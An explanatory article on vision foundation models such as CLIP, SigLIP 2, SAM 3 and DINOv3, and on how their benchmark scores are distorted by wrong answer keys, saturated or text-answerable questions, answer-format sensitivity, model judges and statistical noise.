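# Evaluation problems, hidden biases and adversarial weaknesses of foundation models for computer vision

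## What vision foundation models are and how they are tested

A vision foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on a broad collection of images, often paired with text, and then use for many visual tasks, such as sorting photographs into categories, outlining objects and answering questions about a scene. Previously, developers usually trained a separate network for each task, on images that people had labelled for it. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the common basis for many task-specific systems. Image generators, which produce pictures instead of analysing them, are a separate family with their own tests.

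People compare these models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions. Knowing what the models do and how they are scored helps readers judge how meaningful those scores are.

### The main kinds

A CLIP-type model takes an image and a piece of text and returns a number that measures how well they match. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers (a vector). The type is named after OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. A widely used current version is Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2, which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) present in *SigLIP 2* as a tool for classification and image-text matching, and as the visual part of larger systems.

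A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and returns text. Chat assistants that accept photographs, such as Google's Gemini, are familiar examples.

A promptable segmentation model takes an image and a prompt, and returns a mask for each object, which is the set of pixels that belong to it. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) is the main series of these models. With SAM 1 and SAM 2, the user clicks a point or draws a box, and the model outlines the one object there. SAM 3, described in *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), also accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every instance in the picture. The latest version, according to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), follows up to 16 objects in a single pass through the network and otherwise replaces SAM 3 without further changes. Using phrases instead of clicks changes what can go wrong, because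 the model must interpret the phrase rather than being given a location. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) therefore treats the newer task as semantic inference. Meta acknowledges that SAM 3 has trouble with specialist terms such as "platelet" until it is trained further on a small set of annotated examples.

The DINO models, also from Meta, take only an image as input and produce one vector for the whole image and one for each small patch of it. They are trained without captions or labels, on tasks built from the images themselves. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises DINOv2's training as hiding parts of an image and having the network predict what belongs there. The current version, DINOv3, has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and comes with a set of smaller models trained to imitate it (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues,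 *DINOv3*, 2025). Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* puts the training set at 1.7 billion images. The vectors have no category names attached, so a user who wants categories adds a small classifier and trains it on labelled examples.

### Contrastive training

CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs that Radford and colleagues collected from the internet. Their first attempt trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, which proved slow. They switched to an easier task: given a batch of images and captions, find which caption belongs to which image. For image number *i* in a batch of *N* pairs, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

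$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(v_i, t_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(v_i, t_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of image *i* and $t_j$ is the vector of caption *j*, so $t_i$ belongs to the right caption for image *i*. Sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The temperature $\tau$ (tau) is a positive number learned during training, and a smaller value makes slight differences in similarity count more. The exponential function exp makes every term positive, and the denominator sums over all *N* captions in the batch, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the model's probability for the right caption. Its negative logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. A second loss compares each caption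 with the *N* images in the same way, and training minimises the average of the two losses.

CLIP's training batches each held 32,768 image-caption pairs. Each batch therefore had about 1.07 billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 were correct. A model that gave every caption equal probability would have a loss of log 32,768, or about 10.4.

Anything in a photograph that helps the model tell the right caption from the others lowers the loss. If the background distinguishes the captions as well as the object does, the loss is just as low.

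*Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) explains that SigLIP and SigLIP 2 treat each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question, rather than making all captions in a batch compete as CLIP does. In this account, a sigmoid function turns the similarity between an image and a text into a probability that the two match. The loss does not depend on batch size in the way CLIP's does. Training on matched and mismatched pairs remains the standard approach, and *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) extends SigLIP 2 from images to video and sound.

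### Classifying without training examples

A trained CLIP-type model can sort images into categories for which nobody has given it labelled examples. This is zero-shot classification. Suppose the categories are dog and cat. The user writes two texts, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the photograph. Let the cosine similarities be 0.28 for dog and 0.24 for cat. The model multiplies both by a scale, which is 1 divided by the temperature; Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that. The products are 28 and 24, and the probability of "dog" is

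$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{24}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.98$$

A gap of 0.04 in similarity therefore becomes a probability of 98% for "dog" and 2% for "cat". Much of that confidence comes from the scale. At a temperature of 0.07, where CLIP's training began, the same similarities would give "dog" only about 64%, and the ranking would be the same. The probabilities also depend on the list of labels. Adding "a photo of a wolf", with a similarity of 0.27, lowers the probability of "dog" to 72%, though the photograph's similarity to "dog" has not changed. With only the dog and cat labels, even a picture of a teapot would get probabilities that add up to 100%.

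On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way. It matched the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, although CLIP used none of them. CLIP did poorly at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph node tissue, recognising traffic signs and counting objects.

The wording of the labels affects accuracy even when the images and the network stay the same. ImageNet has one class for cranes that lift loads and another for cranes that fly, and the text encoder cannot distinguish them from the word "crane" alone. Writing "A photo of a …" before each label raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors from 80 such templates raised it by another 3.5.

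### From encoder to language model

A language model works on a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. To make it accept images, developers add a vision encoder and connect it to the language model through a small network called the projector. The encoder typically produces hundreds of vectors, one for each patch of the image. The projector converts them into vectors of the size and type the language model accepts. The language model then processes these vectors in the same sequence as those for the question and writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time.

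Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this 210 times in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, pairing each of 70 encoders with each of three small language models. They first trained only the projector, on 558,000 examples, then trained the projector and language model together on a second set of 665,000. BLIP-2, an earlier system, uses a different bridge, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that extracts from a fixed encoder the information the language model needs.

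Yang and colleagues' recipe keeps the encoder fixed, so the language model can only guess at any visual detail the encoder drops. An encoder's own test score only partly predicts how well the combined system will do. Yang and colleagues compared one common measure, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the encoder's vectors, with the results of the finished systems. The rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the language model. All three language models had under 2 billion parameters, and the correlation could differ for larger ones.

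### One encoder, many products

Training a vision encoder takes a lot of data and compute. SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder were each trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs, according to Siméoni and colleagues. Running an encoder takes much less compute, and if the encoder stays fixed, a single pass over an image can serve several tasks. Few teams therefore train their own. SAM 3 takes its image and text encoders from Perception Encoder, and it powers a Facebook Marketplace feature that shows furniture in the buyer's room. Robotics groups have built DINOv2 and SigLIP into control systems, as *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) notes before testing DINOv3 in the same role. *DINO Soars* (2026) reports that DINOv3 beats specialised satellite-image models on a standard benchmark, although it uses only the red, green and blue channels and they use all the available ones.

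Some encoders also learn from other encoders. In *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) trained a single encoder to imitate SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and SAM 3 together.

Bommasani and colleagues warned early that every system built on a foundation model inherits its defects, and that a shared model is a single point of failure. In SAM 3, for example, the encoder processes each image once and produces features that do not depend on the prompt, according to *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026). Damage to those features can therefore affect every request a user makes about that image.

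### How a score comes about

A test item consists of an image, a question and an answer key. In one example, the image shows a green apple, the question is "What colour is the apple?", and the key is "green". *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision* (Awais, Naseer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, gives this example and describes how a model may answer "red" because so many apples in its training data were red.

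Someone first chooses the images, usually from the web or an existing collection. If the apple photograph, or a near copy, was also in the training data, the test loses some of its value, a problem called contamination. The choice of images also determines which backgrounds appear with which objects, and how often different kinds of people and places appear. Audits of training data examine this too. Sometimes a collection's purpose is unclear. Radford and colleagues note that the pictures in CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny photographs, have a known source, but that it is unclear what "real" task the set measures.

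Some test questions can be answered without the image. If a question asks for the colour of a red apple, a model could get it right by naming the usual colour. A green apple makes a better item because the usual colour is the wrong answer. A test with many items like the red apple has a high blind score, which is the score a model gets when the image is withheld. Questions can also be too easy, or ask only which objects are present and never how they are related.

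Annotators write the reference answers used to test a model, and they may get them wrong. Often there is no single right answer. For SAM 3, Carion and colleagues note that "mouse" may mean the animal or the device, "large" is a matter of opinion, and a mirror may or may not include its frame. They had three experts annotate the test images and allowed for more than one valid interpretation in the scoring.

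The prompt is the text the model receives along with the image. For CLIP it is the label template, whose effects on accuracy are described above; for a multimodal language model it may include an instruction to answer in one word. Testers must then decide whether the reply is correct. If the expected answer is "green" and the model replies "Pale green, probably a Granny Smith", a program that requires an exact match marks the reply wrong. Searching the reply for the word "green" avoids this error, but would also accept "red, not green". Some testers use another language model to judge the replies. Awais and colleagues describe the use of GPT-4 to rate answers from 1 to 10, and call its status as a gold standard debatable.

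The last step is averaging, which can hide weak results. If a model gets 95% right on nine tenths of the images and 45% on the remaining tenth, its overall accuracy is 90%, which doesn't show the worst-group accuracy of 45%. Averaging over several benchmarks can hide weaknesses too. Yang and colleagues give equal weight to eleven benchmarks, which cover reading text, captioning and hallucination (statements with no basis in the image), among other subjects, so a gain in captioning can cancel a loss on hallucination.

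Nobody alters the apple photograph in this sequence. An ordinary score measures clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. Measuring how a model behaves on deliberately altered images requires a separate test.

### Shortcut, distribution shift, adversarial perturbation

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, a pupil might pass a multiple-choice exam by picking the longest option because it is usually correct. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained or tested on and those it is later used on. An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, made to an image deliberately to cause a model to make a mistake. For example, a seller of banned goods might retouch a product photo so that it gets past the marketplace's filter but looks unchanged to buyers.

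The survey by Awais and colleagues was early to describe such weaknesses as a general problem of vision foundation models. Its list of open challenges includes evaluation, limited understanding of context, bias, and vulnerability to adversarial attacks. As an example of bias, it cites a finding that CLIP is more likely to label a person a murderer, a suspect or a missing person when a red circle is drawn around their face, probably because news media circle the faces of criminals in this way. Its examples of context that models struggle to understand are irony and memes. It also repeats other researchers' warning that a model's resistance to the attacks tried so far does not prove that it is robust. The list relies on examples and gives few measurements, and the models it discusses date from 2023 or before, so only new tests can show how far each weakness persists in SigLIP 2, SAM 3 or a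 current chat assistant.

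## Wrong answer keys, fragile scoring and questions that are too easy

The most widely reported score in image recognition is still accuracy on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photographs with one label each. When seven trained annotators rechecked the set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. A model can therefore be marked wrong for a correct answer, or marked right for repeating an error in the answer key. Newer tests for multimodal language models also have faulty answer keys, and scoring the models' replies introduces further errors.

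### How wrong labels got into ImageNet

ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of each category, such as "quill", and then asked people whether each picture showed one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) traces several kinds of error to this procedure. Annotators judged one proposed label at a time, so a feather boa could be accepted as a quill and a school bus as a passenger car. Each picture got a single label even if it showed a desk, a monitor and a keyboard. A few categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are duplicates.

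Beyer and colleagues collected candidate labels from six image models and kept the old label where all six models' predictions matched it. They showed each of the other 24,889 images to five raters, with up to eight candidate labels side by side, and counted a model's answer as right if it matched any label the raters had accepted. A one-point gain on the old labels corresponded to a gain of about 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models they tested, and 0.51 points among the stronger half.

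Some of the later progress came from models guessing which of several correct labels was in the answer key. Pictures of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. Two of the strongest models matched it 71% of the time. Nothing in the picture makes "desktop computer" a better answer than "monitor", so these models must have learned which label ImageNet tends to use.

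Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets, six of them image sets. A program flagged items whose label looked implausible given a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers then checked each flagged item (for the largest sets, a sample of them). The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets and was about 6%, or 2,916 images, for ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is a lower bound because the crowd workers saw only flagged images. Experts found fault with 16% of a sample of unflagged images, which would bring the ImageNet total closer to 20%.

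The estimates of 6%, 12% and 20% differ partly because the researchers counted different things. In more than half of the unflagged images that the experts faulted, the problem was that two labels were correct. Volkov and colleagues count a label as wrong only if it is not one of the correct labels, and their 12% includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. They report separately that a third of all images deserve more than one label.

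Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet before and after correcting these errors and found the overall ranking largely unchanged. Later papers sometimes wrongly cite the study as proof that a 3.3% error rate is enough to alter rankings. But the ranking did change drastically on the mislabelled images alone. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on those images by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Images with a clear correct alternative to their label make up about 2.9% of the set used for this comparison. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 overall if that share reached 9%, a level they consider realistic for test sets that companies put together themselves.

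Current models show a similar pattern in the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues. GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, rises from 72.5% under the old labels to 77.6% under the new ones, and SigLIP 2 rises from 85.8% to 88.4%. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, stays at about 91.4%. Part of the gain comes from a more lenient rule that accepts any of several labels. But on images with one correct label where the old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 gets 46% right and EVA-02 gets 36%. Training on ImageNet's labels therefore gives EVA-02 some advantage under the old labels, though it still leads GPT-5.4 by almost 14 points under the new ones.

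Tests built on ImageNet have the same problems. Volkov and colleagues took images that GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2 labelled the same way and counted how often the answer key gave a different label. This happened for 14.8% of such images in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, and for 2.6% in the same categories of ImageNet itself. They treat the difference as a lower bound on the extra labelling errors in ImageNet-A. This assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs, which is doubtful for a set chosen to be hard.

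### The MMGist audit

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks for multimodal language models, on subjects including mathematics, medicine, diagrams, counting and visual logic. They applied three filters in sequence and kept 7,262 items (31.2%).

| Filter | What it removes | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Items that five models answer correctly without the image more than half the time (80% for yes-no questions) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
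| Saturation | Items on which 12 models average more than 90% with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Defects | Items with a wrong key, an ambiguous question or unreliable scoring | 1,569 | 7,262 |

The first filter deals with a separate weakness, questions that a model can answer from the text alone. For the second filter, Yuan and colleagues ran every item eight times on each of 12 models from five companies, ranging from lightweight to flagship. Across the full pool, 49.7% of items had an average accuracy above 90%. These saturated items use computing time but do little to separate the models, because weak and strong models alike solve them. Running one mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, once over the 18 benchmarks takes 775 GPU hours.

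At the other extreme, all 12 models failed every time on 695 of the 23,250 items. A manual check found that 27.8% of these, about 190, were defective. The reviewers found no defect in the rest, but a benchmark's hardest questions are worth checking before using them as evidence of what models cannot do.

The third filter removes defective items from the 8,831 that survived the first two. Five rules flagged 5,477 of them. One rule flags items that no model solves, another flags items where most replies agree on an answer other than the key, and a third flags items where the scoring program could find an answer in fewer than half of the replies. The other two flag items whose replies disagree strongly. Five models then assessed each flagged item twice, the second time with all the first-round verdicts included in the input. Human experts reviewed the items that at least three models labelled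 defective, and removed the 1,569 they confirmed as defective. Some of these had a wrong key or more than one defensible answer. In others, the scoring program was likely to reject a correct reply because of a synonym, a rounding difference or an unexpected format.

Yuan and colleagues then tested 27 models on both the full pool and the filtered set. The average score fell from 62.0% on the full pool to 41.7% on the filtered set, but the ranking barely changed. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.98 and the same top three models, and 25 of the 27 models moved by two places or fewer. The exceptions were GPT-5, which fell from fifth to eighth, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 18th to 22nd.

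Yuan and colleagues are only partly right to take the 20.3-point fall as a sign that weak questions had inflated the scores. Removing every item that models solve more than 90% of the time lowers the average whatever the quality of those items, so the fall can't be used to measure inflation. They also claim that the filtered set separates models 78% better. This figure is the increase in the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean. The standard deviation, calculated from the published scores, rose only about 20%, from 9.6 to 11.5 points. The rest of the increase comes from dividing by a smaller mean.

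A filter that depends on current models also discards useful items. If 11 of the 12 models always solve an item and the twelfth always fails it, the average is 91.7% and the filter removes the item, even though it reveals a weakness specific to one model. Someone deciding whether to deploy that model would want to keep the item. They would also need easy items to notice that a compressed or retrained version had lost a basic skill.

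The rules also miss some bad items. They flag an item when models contradict the key, disagree with each other or give replies the program cannot read. If most models reproduce a wrong key, as the best ImageNet classifiers did, the item is not flagged. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the models used as judges may share blind spots and that the selection depends on which models were available at the time. They recommend repeating the selection with newer models.

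Saturation varies widely between tests. The second filter removed 74.1% of the remaining items in CountBench, an object-counting test, so CountBench is now of little use for ranking strong models. The same filter removed none of ZeroBench, a set of puzzles designed to be too hard for current models, and 1% of the science test MME-SCI. Scores on ImageNet are close to the ceiling. On images where the old and new labels agree on a single category, EVA-02 scores 96.9% and SigLIP 2 scores 93.6%. On the filtered items for visual logic, the best of the 27 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 40.4%. Newer models have come out since this audit, so the saturated share of the original pool is probably higher now.

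### From a reply to a mark

Even with a good question and a correct key, testers have to work out which answer a model has given. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) built *MMBench*, a multiple-choice test of 3,217 questions, and found that many models ignored the instruction to reply with a letter. A program therefore looked for a letter first, and if it found none, GPT-4 matched the reply to one of the options. On a sample of about 420 replies that the program could not interpret, GPT-4 chose the same option as human readers 91.5% of the time.

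For a small model called VisualGLM-6B, the program found a letter in only 65% of replies. The model's accuracy was 39.9% with the program alone and 63.1% when GPT-4 helped, although the replies were the same. Some replies contain no answer at all. OpenAI's GPT-4v refused to answer 1.8% of questions, mostly ones about identifying a celebrity, and Liu and colleagues counted each refusal as an error. Counting every refusal as correct would have raised its score from 74.3% to at most 76.2%.

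The order of the options matters too, since some models favour a particular letter. MMBench therefore asks a four-option question four times and moves each option along by one place each time. The model gets credit only if it chooses the right option in all four versions. Someone who guesses at random has a one in four chance each time, so the chance of passing all four is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{256} \approx 0.4\%$$

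compared with 25% on a single attempt. A model that always answers "A" never passes, because the right answer is at A in only one of the four versions. The protection is weaker for questions with fewer options: a guesser passes a two-option question 25% of the time.

Scores fell sharply when Liu and colleagues switched to this rule. OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, dropped from 36.7% to 2.6%, so almost all of its apparent ability was guesswork or a preference for certain letters. VisualGLM-6B fell from 63.1% to 36.1%, and even GPT-4v lost 10.8 points. These models are now obsolete, but the drops show why rotated scores can't be compared with single-attempt scores. The rule is also harsh on models that are usually right. A model with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would pass only 66% of the questions if the attempts were independent.

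*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) covers six comparisons of recent models on BLINK, a test of visual perception, in which a smaller model had beaten a larger one. Reordering the answer options changed the size of the smaller model's lead but never reversed it. Rerunning the test in the original order changed the lead by about as much, even though the models always chose their most probable output, so some of the apparent effect of option order may be ordinary variation between runs. A model that is less sensitive to order is also not necessarily more accurate. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested language models on text questions and found that a two-stage prompt made GPT's answers more stable on one benchmark without significantly changing their accuracy.

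Rotating the answer options does not remove the influence of the prompt's layout. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) kept the questions the same and rotated the options, but varied the options' formatting. They combined four kinds of label (such as A/B/C/D or 1/2/3/4), four kinds of punctuation after the label and three ways of separating the options, giving 48 layouts that all mean the same thing to a human reader. Across seven models and five benchmarks, the ranking often changed with the layout. In the most extreme case, LLaVA-OV, an open model, went from second-to-last place to first, and its accuracy changed by almost 50 points.

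One cause is how a language model splits text into tokens, the pieces it processes. The tokenizer may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the plain "A" the model is supposed to output never appears as a separate token in the question. Several models lost accuracy with such layouts. Accuracy varied least across layouts for Gemma-3, whose tokenizer always keeps the letter separate.

Layout still affects larger and newer models, but less strongly. On V*Bench, a test of fine detail in high-resolution images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 72.7% and 81.7% depending on the layout. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored between 78.9% and 81.5%, and scored below the 7B model in 7 of the 48 layouts. GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%. If two models are three points apart on a single layout, another layout could reverse their order.

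Free-form answers avoid the problem of option letters, but someone has to judge them, and testers often use another model. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that score each reply from 1 to 5, choose the better of two replies, or rank several. These tasks are more demanding than GPT-4's job in MMBench, which was only to match a reply to an option. The judge must check the reply against the picture, so it needs the same ability that the test is meant to measure.

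*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 multimodal models as judges on more than 1,800 samples, changing the question, the image or the reply in controlled ways. Many of the judges failed to take proper account of the image or the text, and gave unreliable verdicts when evidence was missing or did not match. Their verdicts also shifted after changes that should have made no difference. A judge that neglects the image could accept "red" for a picture of a green apple. Giving it a written reference answer should help, because it then only has to compare two texts, but any mistake in the reference answer carries over into the score.

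### When more than one mask is correct

Segmentation has no answer letters, but it has the same difficulty with keys. The usual measure compares the model's mask *A* with a reference mask *B* by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The value is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that don't overlap. Take the mirror that SAM 3's developers gave as an ambiguous case, and suppose the glass covers 8,000 pixels and the frame another 2,000. If the reference mask contains only the glass and the model includes the frame, the IoU is 8,000/10,000, or 0.8. A test that requires 0.75 accepts this mask, and one that requires 0.9 rejects it, although the model has made no visual error. To avoid this, testers can collect several acceptable masks and keep the highest IoU:

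$$\text{score}(A)=\max_k \mathrm{IoU}(A,B_k)$$

Taking the best score across three references is fairer, but the result is at least as high as the score against any one of them. It therefore can't be compared with a single-reference score, just as accuracy with several accepted labels can't be compared with the old ImageNet accuracy.

Annotators who agree on the object may still draw its edge differently. If a pole is 10 pixels wide and the model's mask is one pixel too wide on each side, the IoU is 10/12, or 0.83. The same one-pixel margin around a square of 100 by 100 pixels gives 0.96. Small and thin objects therefore get lower scores for equally careful outlines. When Volkov and colleagues had rectangles drawn around objects in ImageNet, their annotators kept disagreeing about where the edges should go and which objects to mark. The instructions were at first to mark everything visible,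 but the result depended on how hard each person looked, so the researchers limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight.

### How much a few points mean

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a different selection of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the size of this variation. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, it is

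$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 900 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 900) = 0.0133, or 1.33 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, about ±2.6 points, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 77.4% to 82.6%. Halving the interval takes four times as many items, and shortening a test widens it. At an accuracy of 50%, the interval is about ±0.6 points on the full MMGist pool of 23,250 items and ±1.2 points on the 7,262 that remain after shortening.

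Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same items, because only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. Suppose model X alone is right on 54 of 900 items and model Y alone on 36. X leads by 18 items, or 2 points. The standard error of this difference is about 1.05 points, so the 95% interval runs from just below zero to just above 4, and the lead could still be due to chance. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a much wider interval, about ±3.7 points.

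The formula assumes that the items are independent. Ten questions about one photograph are not independent, so they provide less information than ten questions about ten photographs. The interval also covers only the error from the choice of items, not errors from wrong keys or from the prompt's layout, which changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 9 points. Adding more items would not reduce those errors.

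### Item response theory

Plain accuracy gives every item the same weight. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each test-taker. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model *i* solves item *j* is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates models just below that difficulty from models just above it. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. For multiple-choice tests, a common extension adds a lower limit, such as 25% for four options, because even the weakest model sometimes guesses right.

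The formula shows why saturated items contribute so little. With *a* = 1, two models with abilities 0 and 1 answer a very easy item (difficulty −4) correctly 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, a gap of about one percentage point. On an item with difficulty 0.5, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time, a gap of about 24 percentage points.

An item has negative discrimination when stronger models do worse on it than weaker ones, which often points to a wrong key. But this check depends on the strong models being right. On the mislabelled images in ImageNet, the networks with the best scores agreed most with the wrong labels, so the check would have missed those errors.

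Estimates of difficulty also reduce the computation needed for testing. In *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method related to item response theory. They ranked images by how many earlier models had classified them correctly, tested each new model on a small selection, and inferred from the ranking which of the other images it would get right. This reduced the computation needed to evaluate about 31,000 models from 180 GPU days to 5 GPU hours. With only 100 test images, the inference was wrong for 15 to 17% of individual images.

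Prabhu and colleagues found that the main limitation was the use of a single ranking from easy to hard, because an item that is easy for one model may be hard for another. The basic formula above has the same limitation, since it gives each model only one ability. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 77.2% of the filtered items on spatial understanding and 31.5% of those on visual logic. A single number for ability would not predict the results of Ovis2-8B, a smaller model that did better than several larger ones at reading diagrams and text but solved only 12.3% of the logic items.

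## Questions that can be answered without the image

In the MMGist audit, Yuan and colleagues made their largest cut by dropping about two fifths of the items because language models could usually answer them without the image. The vision-blind gap is a model's score with the images minus its blind score, the one without them. A model that scores 70% with the images and 50% without them has a gap of 20 points.

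Test designers have tried for almost a decade to remove questions that can be answered without the image. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes several attempts. VQA v2, from 2017, pairs questions with two images that have different correct answers, so a model that gives the same answer for both gets at least one wrong. MMStar's designers discarded questions that language models answered correctly without the image, then chose the final set by hand. The designers of MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the university-level test MMMU, began by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models got right.

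Filtering out questions that some models can answer without the image may leave questions that other models can still answer without it. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gives an example from law, where the blind test hides the question and shows only the answer options. Items were filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% on those that remained. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% of the same items correctly.

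### Knowledge and patterns

Some blind answers come from knowledge that a language model learned in pretraining, its initial training on general text. Brown and colleagues give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?" Refrigerators vary little in height, so a model can answer with a typical figure.

Other blind answers come from regularities in the test itself. VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding with videos of rooms, and the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". CV-Bench includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. A model couldn't infer this from general knowledge about books, but it can learn it from seeing enough of the questions and answers.

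Larger language models affect the two sources differently. Brown and colleagues compared blind scores for LLaVA-OneVision, an open model that comes with language models of three sizes. On MMMU, the blind score rose with size, and moving to a larger language model raised the score more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, the blind score stayed flat and the improvement came from vision. To lower blind scores, designers can rebalance the answers to counting questions, but they can't remove general knowledge from the models, so they have to write questions that models can't answer from that knowledge alone.

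### The Test-set Stress-Test

An ordinary blind test measures what a model can already answer without the image. In their Test-set Stress-Test, Brown and colleagues train a model on the test itself to measure how much it could learn from the test's patterns.

They randomly divide the questions into five parts, called folds. They train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four folds, then test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each fold has been left out once, so every question gets a bias score *s*(*x*) from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, it measures how close the model's estimate is to that answer.

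The average of all the bias scores is the test's overall result. Part of it may come from what Qwen2-7B knew beforehand, so Brown and colleagues subtract the score $s_0(x)$ that the same model gets before this training:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s_0(x)$$

The difference Δ measures how much the model learned from the other questions in the test. The whole procedure takes about 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench.

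| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training on the other folds | Gain | GPT-4o, blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |

The gains are large on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose designers generated the questions from templates. The gain is about zero on MMMU, which doesn't use templates. Yet GPT-4o, a much larger model, answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from pretrained knowledge. GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of the questions, which the stress test can't rule out. The near-zero gain is only a lower bound, because a stronger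 text model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B misses. Counting correct answers instead of averaging probabilities would put the MMMU gain at 5.4 points.

The procedure can reveal differences between benchmarks that an ordinary blind test misses. Before training, Qwen2-7B scores 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training raises its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on VSI-Bench.

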